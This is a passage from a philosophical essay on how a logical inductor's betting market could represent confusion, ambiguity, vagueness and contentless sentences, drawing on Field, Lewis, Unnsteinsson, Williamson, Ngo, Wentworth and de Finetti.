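| accepted by Camp's experts, with 50 cents for yes-and-no | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| true of rest mass | $1 | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| true of relativistic mass | $0 | $1 | $0 | $1 |

The rule in the top row comes from Field's 1973 account, and it breaks the rules of probability. No reading makes both claims true, so the price of "at least one of the two claims" should be the sum of their separate prices. Under Field's rule it is a dollar, even though each claim is worth nothing. An inductor cannot have these payments, because each of its worlds makes either a sentence or its negation true. Field later explored credences that behave this way for borderline cases.

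The second row follows David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators*, which holds that an ambiguous sentence is strictly neither true nor false, but can be true on some disambiguations and false on others. A disambiguation may also give the same word different meanings in different places. If Scrooge walks along the bank on his way to the bank, the first "bank" probably means the riverside and the second the place where he keeps his money. The conjunction therefore pays in the second row, with "mass" meaning rest mass in the first half and relativistic mass in the second.

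Of the rules in the table, only this one pays a dollar on all three sentences that the Newtonian is confident of. But it also pays a dollar on "mass is not the same in every frame", which a Newtonian firmly rejects. It also fits a different way of reasoning. Lewis shows that the arguments that preserve truth on some disambiguation are those of a weak logic called LP. He also shows that requiring them to preserve truth on every disambiguation as well gives a second logic, R-mingle. The step from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" is invalid in both logics, since "A" might be true in one sense and false in another.

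Lewis offers these logics to a pessimist who thinks that ambiguity is everywhere and that we have no unambiguous language in which to remove it. The pessimist refuses to combine premises in ways that could lead to a false conclusion if a word had shifted its meaning. These logics therefore suit someone who suspects that they are confused and wants to limit the resulting errors, unlike the Newtonian, who combines such premises without hesitation. Lewis has no firm view on whether anyone needs to be so pessimistic, and points out that we only have to remove ambiguities that make a sentence true in one sense and false in another.

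The same paper describes another kind of confusion, fragmented belief, which an inductor can represent more easily. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He believed each of these but never all three together, because he used different parts of his beliefs on different occasions. An inductor's early prices could follow the same pattern, with 95 cents for each sentence and 2 cents for the conjunction, until traders profited from the mismatch. But the Newtonian is also confident of the conjunction, so fragmented belief does not explain the confusion about mass.

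Ordinary usage doesn't provide a payment rule either. Frost-Arnold and Beebe gave Fred's story to 214 undergraduates and analysed the answers of the 79 percent who had understood that Ant A and Ant B were different ants. When both readings give the same answer, most of these students gave it too: 82 percent called "Charley is an ant" true, and 87 percent called "Charley is an elephant" false. When told that only Ant A was eating, 21 percent of those asked called "Charley is eating now" true, 1 percent false, 33 percent both, and 19 percent neither, while 27 percent did not know. When another group considered Fred saying "Charley is eating" while looking at Ant A, the share who answered "true" rose only to 35 percent.

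Across all the questions, contextualist views matched the students' answers best, at 57 or 68 percent depending on the scoring. The versions of Lewis's and Field's standards scored 50 to 55 percent, and views on which no simple sentence about Charley is true scored about 10 percent. This is evidence against calling off every bet about Charley, but it doesn't settle the hard bets.

A share could also pay according to the meaning that people eventually give the word. David Papineau (1996) recommends tightening a scientific term's definition when the term turns out not to pick out one thing, and physicists have largely done this for "mass". Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that the use of relativistic mass had declined over the previous fifteen years and that most physicists simply called rest mass "mass". Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, discusses a letter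 in which Einstein advised against the idea of relativistic mass. Under this rule, a share in "mass is the same in every frame" would pay a dollar.

But the Newtonian was not predicting how physicists would use the word "mass" three centuries later. If physicists had chosen the other convention, the share would have paid nothing, even though every fact about moving bodies would have been the same. The question may also still be open, since *From Mass to Energy-Momentum* (2026) argues that mass loses its central place in relativistic field theory, where energy and momentum are fundamental.

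### A false belief in identity

*Confusion is corruptive belief in false identity* (Unnsteinsson, 2016) defends a simpler account. Someone who takes two things for one falsely believes that they are identical, as Fred does when he believes that Ant A is Ant B. Someone who takes one thing for two falsely believes that they are distinct, or at least fails to believe that they are identical, like Lois Lane, who doesn't realise that Superman is Clark Kent.

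Camp and Ruth Millikan had objected that Fred cannot believe this. Unnsteinsson discusses the objection using identical twins, Bill and Biff, who trick an acquaintance into thinking they are one man called Phil. Believing that Bill is Biff seems to require a separate idea of each twin, but the acquaintance has only a single idea, "Phil".

Unnsteinsson answers by separating the confused person's language from the language of the theorist who describes them. The theorist can use the names "Bill" and "Biff" to describe a belief that the acquaintance holds only implicitly. If Bella greets Biff with "Hi Bill", we ordinarily explain it by saying that she thinks this man is Bill. Similarly, we can say that a Newtonian who calculates a momentum of 0.6 thinks that rest mass is momentum divided by velocity. This extends the account beyond Unnsteinsson's own cases. He sets "mass" aside because a whole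 scientific community shared that confusion, and nobody could have escaped it just by being more careful.

A logical inductor suits implicit beliefs because it also prices sentences that nobody has ever thought of. The payment problem also becomes easier, because "Rest mass is the same quantity as relativistic mass" is a clear sentence that turned out to be false, so a share in it pays nothing. In Unnsteinsson's account, the theorist mentions the word "Charley" but never uses it, so a market built on this account doesn't have to sell shares in what Fred says about Charley.

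The account also shows what was right about the weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose the Newtonian has a credence of 0.99 that the two quantities are the same. If they are, both claims about mass are true on either reading. The remaining 0.01 is on the possibility that relativity is correct, and there the weights apply. The credences are then

- 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.997 that mass is the same in every frame,
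- 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.993 that momentum is mass times velocity,
- 0.99 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 that both are true.

These credences fit a confident Newtonian. If this person then learns that the quantities differ, the credences become 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which fit someone who has noticed the ambiguity but has not yet found out which meaning to use. A single coherent set of credences covers both states and the change from one to the other, and even a logically omniscient reasoner could have it. Unnsteinsson does not give this set, but it follows from combining the two accounts.

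The account makes it hard to tell confusion from uncertainty. Unnsteinsson accepts that someone who suspends judgment about a true identity may count as confused. He imagines a second Lois Lane who hopes that Superman will save her, wonders whether Clark Kent has read Shakespeare, and has no opinion on whether they are the same man. By this standard, an inductor that has not yet determined that two programs print the same number is confused about that number. But this is logical uncertainty, since the meanings of both programs are clear. To keep the distinction, we would have to count only confident mistakes about identity as confusion. Even then, a confident mistake about two clearly defined numbers looks more like an arithmetic error than confusion.

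If Fred needs a belief that Charley is Charley before he can combine two thoughts about Charley, he might need another belief to connect that one to the first two, and so on. Unnsteinsson, in *Inference and identity*, argues that this possible regress does not defeat the view that some inferences depend on beliefs about identity. The regress never starts for an inductor, because the rules of the language already connect two sentences that contain the same symbol. An inductor needs a sentence about identity only when the symbols differ, as "rest mass" and "relativistic mass" do.

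The more serious limit is that the theorist must already have the two unconfused terms. We can name the belief that misled Newtonians because Einstein's theory supplied words for both quantities. Field suspects that some terms in our best current theory of gravity, such as "the Ricci tensor", are now in the position "mass" was in before Einstein. Physicists have reason to think these terms make no sense at very small scales, but don't yet know what should replace them. An inductor that modelled a physicist today might already assign a probability to the false belief behind such a term, but nobody could yet identify the sentence that expresses it.

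## Baldness and extinction: questions with borderline answers

Newton's word "mass" caused trouble because the world contained two quantities where physicists expected one. "Bald" has unclear cases even without a surprise like that. A man with no hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair is not, but for some men in between, the question seems to have no answer, even for someone who has counted every hair. Philosophers call these borderline cases and call words that have them vague. People can use a vague word like "bald" without being confused, but they become confused if they treat a borderline question as one that more counting or more thought would answer.

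In the discussion under *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Richard Ngo gives a case in which more depends on the answer. A friend predicts that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. Ngo asks whether the prediction covers futures in which people have genetically engineered themselves into a different species, have become uploads (minds running on computers), or are all frozen in the hope of revival. Ngo supposes that the friend had considered none of these, and concludes that there is no fact about whether the prediction covered them.

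### Low credence in both answers

In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field proposes that someone who thinks there is no fact of the matter about a sentence should have low credence in both the sentence and its negation. Someone certain that Joe is a borderline case should have credence 0 in both "Joe is bald" and "Joe is not bald". Their credence in "Joe is bald or Joe is not bald" should still be 1, because Field keeps classical logic.

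To calculate these credences, Field starts with an ordinary probability function P for a language that includes the word "determinately". The credence in a sentence A is then

Q(A) = P(determinately A).

Suppose Joe is wearing a hat, and P assigns probability 0.3 to his being determinately bald, 0.5 to his being determinately not bald, and 0.2 to his being a borderline case. The credence in "Joe is bald" is then 0.3 and the credence in "Joe is not bald" is 0.5. These total only 0.8 because the other 0.2 is the credence that he is borderline. If the hat comes off and he is clearly borderline, both credences fall to 0. If the only uncertainty were about what was under the hat, with no chance of a borderline case, the two credences would total 1 as usual.

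Field explains "determinately" by its role in thought, because the obvious definition, "true on every legitimate precise reading", needs the same notion to say which readings are legitimate. Field compares the word to "chance". Nobody can define objective chance in simpler terms, but we understand it through its connection with credences, since someone who is sure that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads has a credence of 0.5 in heads. Similarly, to regard a question as borderline is to have credences in its two answers that total less than 1. Field would apply this to the continuum hypothesis too. A set theorist whose credences total 1 may ask which answer is right and look for evidence, while one whose credences total less will consider each answer worth developing.

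A low total can have another cause, however. Suppose someone knows only that a bent coin has a chance of landing heads somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and reports the lowest figure for each side. The figures for heads and tails are both 0.2, though there is nothing borderline about how a coin lands. Field answers that such figures break a law that Q obeys:

Q(B or C) ≥ Q(B) + Q(C) − Q(B and C).

Suppose we toss a fair coin alongside the bent one. Let B be "the fair coin lands heads" and C be "the two coins match". Both have a probability of 0.5, whatever the bent coin's bias. The lowest probability of "B and C" is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the law requires the lowest probability of "B or C" to be at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9. But it is only 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. So credences in several related sentences can show a difference between borderline cases and poor information, even when credences in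 one sentence and its negation don't.

### Sixty cents for a sure dollar

A logical inductor cannot maintain such credences indefinitely. Suppose that "Joe is bald" and "Joe is not bald" cost 30 cents each every day. A trader can buy one share of each for 60 cents. Exactly one of the sentences is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth a dollar and the trader gains 40 cents without risk. After 1,000 days, it has gained $400. To prevent this, the two prices must add up to a dollar in the long run. The trader needs no information about Joe's hair, and the deductive process never has to settle whether he is bald.

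This is a Dutch book, and it assumes that exactly one of the two shares pays. The definition of a world guarantees this inside the market, but a real bookmaker would have to look at Joe and decide. If the bookmaker judged Joe neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and paid on neither share, the trader would lose 60 cents.

In his essay, Ngo objects to the same premise. He notes that logical induction, which he calls Garrabrant induction, drops the requirement that credences obey the probability axioms at every moment but keeps the assumption that they attach to propositions that are either true or false. He therefore thinks it doesn't go far enough.

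### An unknown boundary

Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, defend the premise. They hold that a borderline sentence is either true or false and that we can't find out which. On this view there is an exact number of hairs at which baldness ends. Field sets out Williamson's argument using a man who may or may not be rich, and it works equally well for Joe. Joe is either bald or not bald. If he is bald, that is a fact, and if he isn't, that is a fact too, so there is a fact either way. An epistemicist would therefore regard the trader's 40 cents as a fair penalty for having low credences in both answers.

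By default, a logical inductor models vagueness as epistemicism does, as uncertainty about where a sharp boundary lies. Suppose the accepted list includes the claims that a man with no hairs is bald, that a man with 100,000 is not, and that losing hair never stops a bald man from being bald. Every plausible world then has exactly one point at which a single extra hair ends baldness. Eventually the claim "there is such a point" costs a dollar, while each of the 100,000 possible points might cost a thousandth of a cent.

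These prices explain the ancient sorites puzzle well. If one more hair never ends baldness, we can add hairs one at a time and conclude that everybody is bald. The inductor assigns a credence of 0.99999 to each step of the form "if a man with n hairs is bald, so is a man with n + 1", but a credence of 0 to the claim that all the steps hold, so it can reject the conclusion even though each step is almost certain.

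Field nevertheless finds epistemicism "beyond belief", because it blurs the difference between a fact that nobody can discover and the absence of any fact. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no experiment could reveal whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous. Lorentz thought there was an answer anyway and Einstein didn't, and physicists have generally taken this to be a real disagreement. Current theories may also imply that nobody outside a black hole can learn certain details about its interior, but questions about those details don't seem to be like the question about Joe.

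An epistemicist can reply that knowing about the black hole is only physically impossible, while knowing about Joe is conceptually impossible. Field answers that if there is a hidden fact about baldness, our inability to detect it is merely a "medical limitation" and has nothing to do with concepts. Whoever is right, the distinction doesn't affect an inductor. Unless the accepted list settles whether Joe is bald, the inductor assigns "Joe is bald" a probability as it would any other independent sentence.

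One possible repair is to add "determinately" to the inductor's language. "Joe is a borderline case" could then have its own price, close to a dollar, while "Joe is bald" stayed at 40 cents. This would pass the second test by distinguishing Joe's case from an ordinary unknown.

*Indeterminacy and Triviality* shows that a plausible principle about the word "determinately" leads to a puzzle. According to the principle, anyone who is certain that Frida is tall should also be certain that she is determinately tall. Otherwise they would bet everything on her being tall while thinking there might be no fact that settles the bet.

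An inductor would have to violate the principle to use the word "determinately" for borderline cases. Its prices conditional on "Joe is bald" form another inductor, which is certain that he is bald. If the principle applies to this inductor too, it is certain that he is determinately bald. So the original inductor gives no credence to his being bald but not determinately so, and "Joe is determinately bald" has the same price as "Joe is bald". By the same reasoning, "Joe is determinately not bald" has the same price as "Joe is not bald". The prices of "Joe is bald" and "Joe is not bald" add up to a dollar, so the other two do as well, which leaves nothing for "Joe is a borderline case".

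### Changing what the shares pay

The alternative is to drop the premise that exactly one share pays. *Probability and nonclassical logic* (Williams 2013) describes a theorem by Jeff Paris that shows which credences then avoid a sure loss. Each way the world could be gives a list of what every share would pay. A set of prices is safe from a Dutch book exactly when it is a weighted average of these lists.

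With the usual payments, the shares in "Joe is bald" and "Joe is not bald" pay either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and any weighted average of these totals 1. If neither share pays when Joe is borderline, then (0, 0) is a third possibility. Prices of 30 cents each are now safe, because

(0.3, 0.3) = 0.3 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) + 0.4 × (0, 0).

Williams explains that arguments from accuracy generalise in the same way. With only the usual two possibilities, credences of 0.3 and 0.3 are less accurate than 0.5 and 0.5 whichever answer is true. If inaccuracy is the sum of the squared errors, the first pair scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 and the second scores 0.5. But if Joe is borderline and the ideal credences are 0 and 0, the first pair scores 0.18 and the second still scores 0.5, so low credences in both answers are no longer guaranteed to be less accurate.

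Paris's theorem does not tell us what a share should pay in a borderline case. Williams interprets the payment as the credence that an omniscient person would have. The rival accounts disagree about that person's credences once they know that Joe is borderline:

| Account of the borderline case | Joe is bald | Joe is not bald | Joe is bald or not bald |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer is true, but nobody can know which | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 | 1 |
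| Neither answer is determinately true, and logic stays classical | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither answer is true, nor is the claim that one of them is | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both answers are half true | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both answers are true | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row matches Field's proposal from 2000. A share pays only if its sentence is true on every precise reading, a rule that follows from Field's earlier account of "mass". Williams reports that the weighted averages of these payments are exactly the "belief functions" that Glenn Shafer developed for other purposes. Field shows that Q is a belief function.

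Field later adopted a view closer to the third row. *No fact of the matter* argues that we must reject the law of excluded middle, the principle that every sentence of the form "A or not A" holds, to make sense of questions without a determinate answer. While Joe is wearing his hat, the credence in "Joe is bald or not bald" would then be 0.8 instead of 1.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends degrees of truth, as in the fourth row, and treats a credence as an expected degree of truth. With the hat on, the credence in "Joe is bald" is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4, and the credence in "Joe is not bald" is 0.6. These total 1, so the trader who buys both shares makes nothing. But someone with a credence of 0.5 in "Joe is bald" could be certain that he is borderline, or could think he is equally likely to be clearly bald or clearly not bald. The credence in "Joe is bald and not bald"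 distinguishes these cases. On the usual rules for degrees of truth, "A and B" is only as true as the less true of its parts. The credence is therefore 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second, but an inductor's price for the sentence always goes to 0.

Degrees of truth also give the liar sentence a value. It is as true as its own negation, so it is half true. A commenter on Ngo's essay points out that adding a single middle value is not enough, because "this sentence is either false or half true" then has no consistent value. A full range of degrees avoids this problem if every predicate for degrees of truth varies continuously. Logical induction likewise requires traders' orders to vary continuously, and in both cases continuity guarantees that a consistent value exists.

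Stephen Schiffer thinks borderline cases call for a separate kind of partial belief, with its own rules. Roughly, someone who half-believes in this way that Joe is bald and that he is thin should also half-believe that he is both. By contrast, the credence that two independent tosses of a fair coin will both land heads is 0.25. Schiffer's rules give the same half-belief to "bald but not thin", "thin but not bald" and "neither". If these half-beliefs were share prices, a trader could sell one share in each of the four combinations for a total of $2 and owe only $1. An inductor has just one price for each sentence and cannot mark some prices as following different rules.

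Schiffer's proposal clearly distinguishes uncertainty from borderline cases, but the two can occur together. While Joe is wearing his hat, we are uncertain whether he is a borderline case, so we need a way to combine the two kinds of belief. Field prefers a single account that has ordinary credence as a special case.

Any account must also cover how to act. Someone about to be uploaded might think it is indeterminate whether they will survive. If they are selfish and have a credence of 0.5 in surviving, they would pay half as much for the upload's comfort as for their own. Williams argues against such hedging in separate work on these decisions. On this view, a rational person picks an answer arbitrarily, acts on it fully, and keeps to it in later choices. They would treat the upload either as themselves or as a stranger, and neither is how someone with a credence of 0.5 would act.

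### A market with borderline payments

Garrabrant and colleagues do not consider other payments, but their method of finding prices would still work as long as every payment is between zero and a dollar.

Suppose we value shares using sets of plausible worlds instead of single worlds, and a share pays only if its sentence is true in every world in the set. Each world in a set represents one precise reading. Once the accepted list settles a digit of pi, every set gives the same answer, so exactly one of the shares in "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" pays. A trader that kept buying such pairs for 60 cents would eventually collect a dollar on each, so the two prices for later digits would have to total close to a dollar even before anyone had calculated those digits. But if the list never settles whether Joe is bald, some sets contain both worlds where he is bald and worlds where he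 isn't, so neither share is sure to pay and the prices could stay at 30 cents each forever.

This market would come closer to passing the second test than an ordinary inductor does, because a low total would rule out a question about a digit of pi. But it would allow low totals for all independent sentences, including "ZFC is consistent", without requiring them for any. To force both prices to zero, the deductive process would have to list Joe as a borderline case, and someone would have to supply that judgement.

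### The meaning as a hidden variable

John Wentworth, who wrote the most substantial reply to Ngo, thinks vagueness needs no new payments or degrees of truth. In his view, calling "large" more or less true of something misses the interesting fact that people interpret the word differently in different contexts. If someone says a shop is 500 metres away, we should ask how large an error they would accept, which is a number of metres rather than a degree of truth.

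For the prediction about extinction, Wentworth would add a hidden variable that stands for the meaning of the sentence. The words, the rest of the conversation and anything the friend says about their intentions are evidence about it. Ngo asked what would determine the variable's value for someone who already knew every physical fact and every logical consequence. Wentworth answered that nothing would. A variable in a person's model can be useful without standing for anything in the world.

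He compares this to the temperature of a gas in a simple statistical model. The particles' velocities follow a bell curve whose width depends on the temperature, so one can estimate the temperature from them. With 200 particles at about 300 kelvin, someone who knew every velocity would still be unsure of the temperature by about 17 kelvin, because slightly different bell curves could have produced the same velocities. The comparison is imperfect because this uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the number of particles grows, whereas further facts about the friend might never favour one meaning of "extinct" over another.

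A calculation shows how the proposal differs from Field's. Suppose the probability that biological humans are still alive in 100 years is 0.7, that only uploads are left is 0.2, and that nobody is left is 0.1. Suppose also that we give equal weight to a strict meaning of "humanity", which excludes uploads, and a loose one, which includes them.

| | Hidden variable: extinct | Hidden variable: not extinct | Field: extinct | Field: not extinct |
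|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| After learning that only uploads are left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Wentworth's credences always total 1, so a logical inductor can have them. It only needs sentences about which meaning applies, and if the accepted list never settles those sentences, their prices stay strictly between 0 and 1. It would pass the first test for a person who realises that "extinct" could mean several things, and it could also work out that its credence depends on which meaning is chosen. However, an epistemicist, who unlike Wentworth believes that "extinct" has one correct meaning that nobody can discover, would have the same prices and agree with Wentworth about every bet.

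In a later review of his own essay, Ngo objects that vagueness, unlike uncertainty, does not obey the laws of probability. Suppose Wentworth has a credence between 0.8 and 0.9 in "the Earth is a sphere", because it is unclear how round a sphere has to be. Every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre, so he should have at least as much credence in "every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre". But that is plainly false, because the Earth has mountains.

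Giving "sphere" two weighted meanings makes the credences coherent, though Ngo expects clever replies of this sort to miss the core of the problem. If a loose meaning has a weight of 0.85 and a strict one has a weight of 0.15, the credence in "the Earth is a sphere" is 0.85. The statement about distances from the centre is true only on the strict meaning, so its credence is 0.15. No single meaning makes both statements true, so the false conclusion gets 0. But like the weights on the two readings of Newton's "mass", these credences don't describe people who readily accept both statements.

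In practice we may not need to remove much of the vagueness. One commenter argues that a word only needs to be precise enough that the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect any important decision. Another points out that forecasting a vague outcome such as extinction can be much easier than defining it. In the example above, the probability of extinction is 0.3 on the strict meaning and 0.1 on the loose one. That range would be narrow enough for some decisions, but not for deciding whether to support mass uploading.

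In his review, Ngo suggests that uncertainty arises within a fixed way of using language, while vagueness involves choosing between ways of using it. People make such choices to coordinate with each other, and perhaps different parts of one mind do too. He hopes to formalize this idea. For the third test, his view implies that clearing up the question about extinction means settling on a use for the word. An inductor can calculate the consequences of each use, but its market has no step for adopting one.

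### Traders' earnings as degrees of truth

Ngo would rather assess whole models of the world than separate sentences. For example, a model of the Earth as a sphere works very well in astronomy but badly for choosing where to ski, and it is closer to the truth than a model of the Earth as flat. He admits that "closer to the truth" has no generally accepted definition. He thinks the most promising approach may be to interpret the money that traders earn in Garrabrant induction as a measure of closeness to the truth.

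The suggestion has some appeal. If a market sold shares in claims about the distances between cities, a trader that assumed a spherical Earth could make money from prices based on a flat one. That trader would still leave some profit for one that allowed for the slight flattening at the poles.

But earnings also depend on the other traders. Once prices reflect the spherical model, a trader that uses it can earn nothing more from it, though the model is as accurate as before. A trader that profits from a difference in price between φ and "not not φ" may earn a lot without any model of the world. Ngo notes that traders can interact strategically, which makes them more like agents than like typical models. Earnings also can't show how true "humanity is extinct" is when only uploads are left, because traders' profits on that sentence depend on someone's decision about when its share pays.

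Kaarel Hänni raises a different objection in the comments, which Ngo says deserves a substantive response. In logic, a model is a structure that makes a set of axioms true. When people model a situation in ordinary thought, they do something more like drawing an analogy with one they already know how to handle. The analogy may be useful even if no consistent structure could satisfy its rules. Hänni's tentative example is how physicists calculate with infinite quantities. An inductor's worlds can't accommodate this kind of thinking, but a trader could use contradictory rules to choose its bets and still make money if those bets turned out well.

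## Five o'clock on the sun: a sentence that may say nothing

Most men are clearly bald or clearly not, so "bald" has a meaning even though it leaves some cases open. But a sentence made of familiar words in a familiar order may have no meaning at all. Ludwig Wittgenstein gives an example in section 350 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone who understands "it is five o'clock here" may think they also understand "it is five o'clock on the sun", and explain that it means the time there is the same as it is here when it is five o'clock. Wittgenstein objects that this explanation doesn't help, because we don't know when to call the time on the sun "the same" as ours. He was warning against explaining "he is in pain" in a similar way, by saying that he has the same thing I have when I am in pain.

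J. L. Mackie replied in 1981 that we can easily give the sentence a sense. "Five o'clock" is always short for five o'clock by some standard, such as Greenwich Mean Time. We could extend each time zone into space, just as people on the top floor of a skyscraper use the same time as people on the ground. It would then be five o'clock on the sun whenever the sun was above a place where it was five o'clock. Hauptli (2004), in *Perpetual Noon and Strained Analogies*, points out that it is noon wherever the sun is overhead, so on Mackie's reading the sentence is always false. Hauptli doesn't rule out a better extension, but thinks we would first have to look at how people assign times to places. The crew of a space city that stayed above one point on Earth might keep the time used below, but a crew orbiting another star would be unlikely to set its clocks by whether it was above Toledo or London.

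### What a program can check

A program can check whether a sentence is grammatical, but a grammatical sentence may still lack content, meaning something that could be true or false. In the language of arithmetic the difference doesn't matter, because the rules for building a sentence also determine what it claims about numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues rely on this, and their market has a price for every grammatical sentence. A similar market for English would include a price for "it is five o'clock on the sun".

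A stricter grammar could try to exclude empty sentences. Bertrand Russell did something like this for sets. Under his restrictions, "this set is a member of itself" is meaningless, so nobody can state the paradox that ruined Frege's system. Ofra Magidor's *Category Mistakes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a similar proposal for English that Noam Chomsky made in 1965. Category mistakes are sentences such as "the number two is green". Chomsky's grammar labels nouns as animate or abstract, for example, and allows each verb to take only nouns with certain labels. "Admire" requires an animate subject, so "sincerity admires the boy" is ungrammatical.

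The labels would have to be very specific. Hebrew has one verb for picking grapes but no other fruit, and another for putting on socks but not gloves, so the grammar would need labels for grapes and socks. A worse problem is that whether a sentence makes sense can depend on what the speaker has in mind, which a program can't determine from the words alone. For example, "the thing I am thinking about is green" is fine if the speaker is thinking about a pen but odd if it's the number two.

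### Meaningless or merely false?

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with category mistakes such as "the number two is green". On some accounts, a logical inductor can price them without difficulty. If the sentence is simply false, its price should go to zero and the price of its negation should go to a dollar.

Gilbert Ryle, who coined the term "category mistake", thought that these sentences were meaningless. By 1954 this view was so widespread that Arthur Prior complained that anyone who called them false counted as a heretic. W. V. Quine dismissed the orthodox view as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". It still has considerable support, but Magidor sets out several arguments against it. "John dreamt that the number two is green" makes sense, unlike "John dreamt that rides boy the on", which suggests that "the number two is green" makes sense too. Also, a theory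 that explains how "the desk is green" and "two is prime" get their meanings from their parts will probably assign a meaning to "two is green". Similarly, a formal language with a name for two and a predicate for green contains the sentence "two is green".

Perhaps the sentences have a meaning but no content. "I am tall" has the same meaning whoever uses it, but its content depends on whether the speaker is Sophie or Jim. This distinction suits Wittgenstein's example, which Magidor doesn't discuss. "It is five o'clock there" has an ordinary meaning, but it may have no content if "there" is the sun.

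Others think the sentences have content but are neither true nor false. Timothy Williamson argues that this leads to a contradiction. The claim that two is green is true if and only if two is green, and false if and only if two is not green. So if the claim is not true, two is not green, and if it is also not false, it is not the case that two is not green. Defenders of the view have to reject at least one of these rules about truth, and can point out that the liar sentence already gives us a reason to.

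Calling the sentences false also has problems. "2+2=5" is false too, but it isn't odd in the same way. And if "the number two is green" is false, then "the number two isn't green" should be obviously true, but it sounds just as odd.

In a 2013 book, Magidor defended another explanation of the oddness, based on presupposition. "George stopped smoking" and "George hasn't stopped smoking" both presuppose that George used to smoke. Similarly, "the number two is green" and its negation both presuppose that the number two has a colour. "If numbers have colours, the number two is green" is not odd, because its first half supplies the presupposition. On this account, "it is five o'clock on the sun" would presuppose that the sun has a local time. Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence with a failed presupposition can still be false. If it can, an inductor could give the sentence about the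 sun a price of zero without misrepresenting anything.

### Why does it seem to make sense?

In *Righting a Wrong Question*, Yudkowsky (2008) recommends replacing "Why do I have free will?" with "Why do I think I have free will?" The belief exists and has causes, so the second question has an answer even if the first is confused. We can therefore use this method without first deciding whether the original question has content.

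Yudkowsky illustrates this with a belief about wearing socks. Light reflects from the socks to the retina, which sends signals to the brain, so the socks are part of the explanation for the belief. If a mirage makes someone believe there is a lake in the desert, the explanation for that belief doesn't include a lake. "I believe in free will because I have it" isn't an adequate explanation, because each step has to be small and use terms that are not themselves confusing. *Dissolving the Question*, an essay in the same series, argues that this work matters because proving a question meaningless may leave a person as confused as before. The proof doesn't explain what goes on in the mind of someone who finds the question meaningful.

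We learn to say "it is five o'clock in" followed by the name of a place, and this works everywhere we are likely to go. "On the sun" fits the same pattern. But local time on Earth roughly follows the sun's position in the sky, and the sun has no position in its own sky. This may be enough to explain why we seem to understand Wittgenstein's sentence, and the explanation doesn't mention any fact about what time it is on the sun.

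The method assumes that "I think I have free will" has content even if "I have free will" doesn't. *Nonsense and Illusions of Thought* (Cappelen 2013) discusses an argument against this assumption. If someone only seems to be thinking that p, they must falsely believe "I was thinking that p". But if p is nonsense, this belief seems to be nonsense too, so it can't be false. Cappelen thinks the argument fails. We can also avoid the problem by asking why a sentence seems to have content, because we only need to quote the sentence to ask this.

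Yudkowsky's essay is about people, but an inductor could apply a similar question to its own prices. The algorithm's calculations always explain a sentence's price, and the inductor's language can describe them. For example, the inductor could assign a probability to the claim that the price would have settled elsewhere if the algorithm had listed its traders in a different order. As with the continuum hypothesis, this claim could be true of an empty sentence that the accepted list never settles. But it could also be true of "ZFC is consistent", which does have content. The explanation of a price can therefore show that no proof fixed it, but not that the sentence is empty.

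### Betting on whether a sentence has content

The natural way to repair the market is to sell shares in claims about the sentence, though Garrabrant and colleagues do not propose this. Let S be "it is before noon on the sun". Someone without a watch might suspect that S has no content, but think that it could mean "it is before noon by Greenwich time". Suppose their credence is 0.2 that S is true, 0.2 that it is false, and 0.6 that it has no content. Exactly one of these claims is correct, so their prices add up to a dollar, as an inductor requires.

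A share that pays a dollar only if S is true costs 20 cents, and so does a share that pays only if S is false. The low total resembles Field's low credences in both answers to a borderline question. But the seller could instead offer a refund if S has no content. The fair price x of this bet satisfies

x = 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × x,

which gives x = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The refunded bet therefore costs 50 cents, the same as a bet on a fair coin. It would still cost 50 cents if the three credences were 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, because the refund removes any risk from the possibility that S is empty.

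So the refunded bet can have the same price for a sentence that is almost certainly empty as for a coin toss. The price of "S has no content" is 60 cents in the first example and 99.8 cents in the second, but would be zero for the coin. With both prices, an inductor can represent the difference between suspecting that a question is empty and merely being uncertain.

Bruno de Finetti, who helped found the betting account of probability, used the same kind of bet to explain conditionals. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2020), in *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals*, describe how in the 1930s he gave "if A, then C" three possible values. It is true if A and C both hold, false if A holds and C doesn't, and null if A is false. Suppose someone bets that if Mary was in Paris yesterday, she will be in Turin tomorrow. If she wasn't in Paris, the bet is off and, as Gilio (2022) specifies, the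 bettor gets the money back.

Égré and colleagues define the assertability of a conditional "if A, then C" as the probability that it is true, given that it is either true or false. This equals the probability of C given A. For S, the same formula gives 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, which is the price of the refunded bet. So a refunded bet on S is a bet that S is true, on the condition that S has content.

An inductor's traders can reproduce the refunded bet with ordinary shares. A trader can buy one share in "S is true" for 20 cents and half a share in "S has no content" for 30 cents. Together they cost 50 cents and are worth a dollar if S is true, nothing if it is false, and 50 cents if it has no content. *The laws of non-bivalent probability* (2006) gives general conditions under which betting prices avoid a sure loss when some sentences have no truth value.

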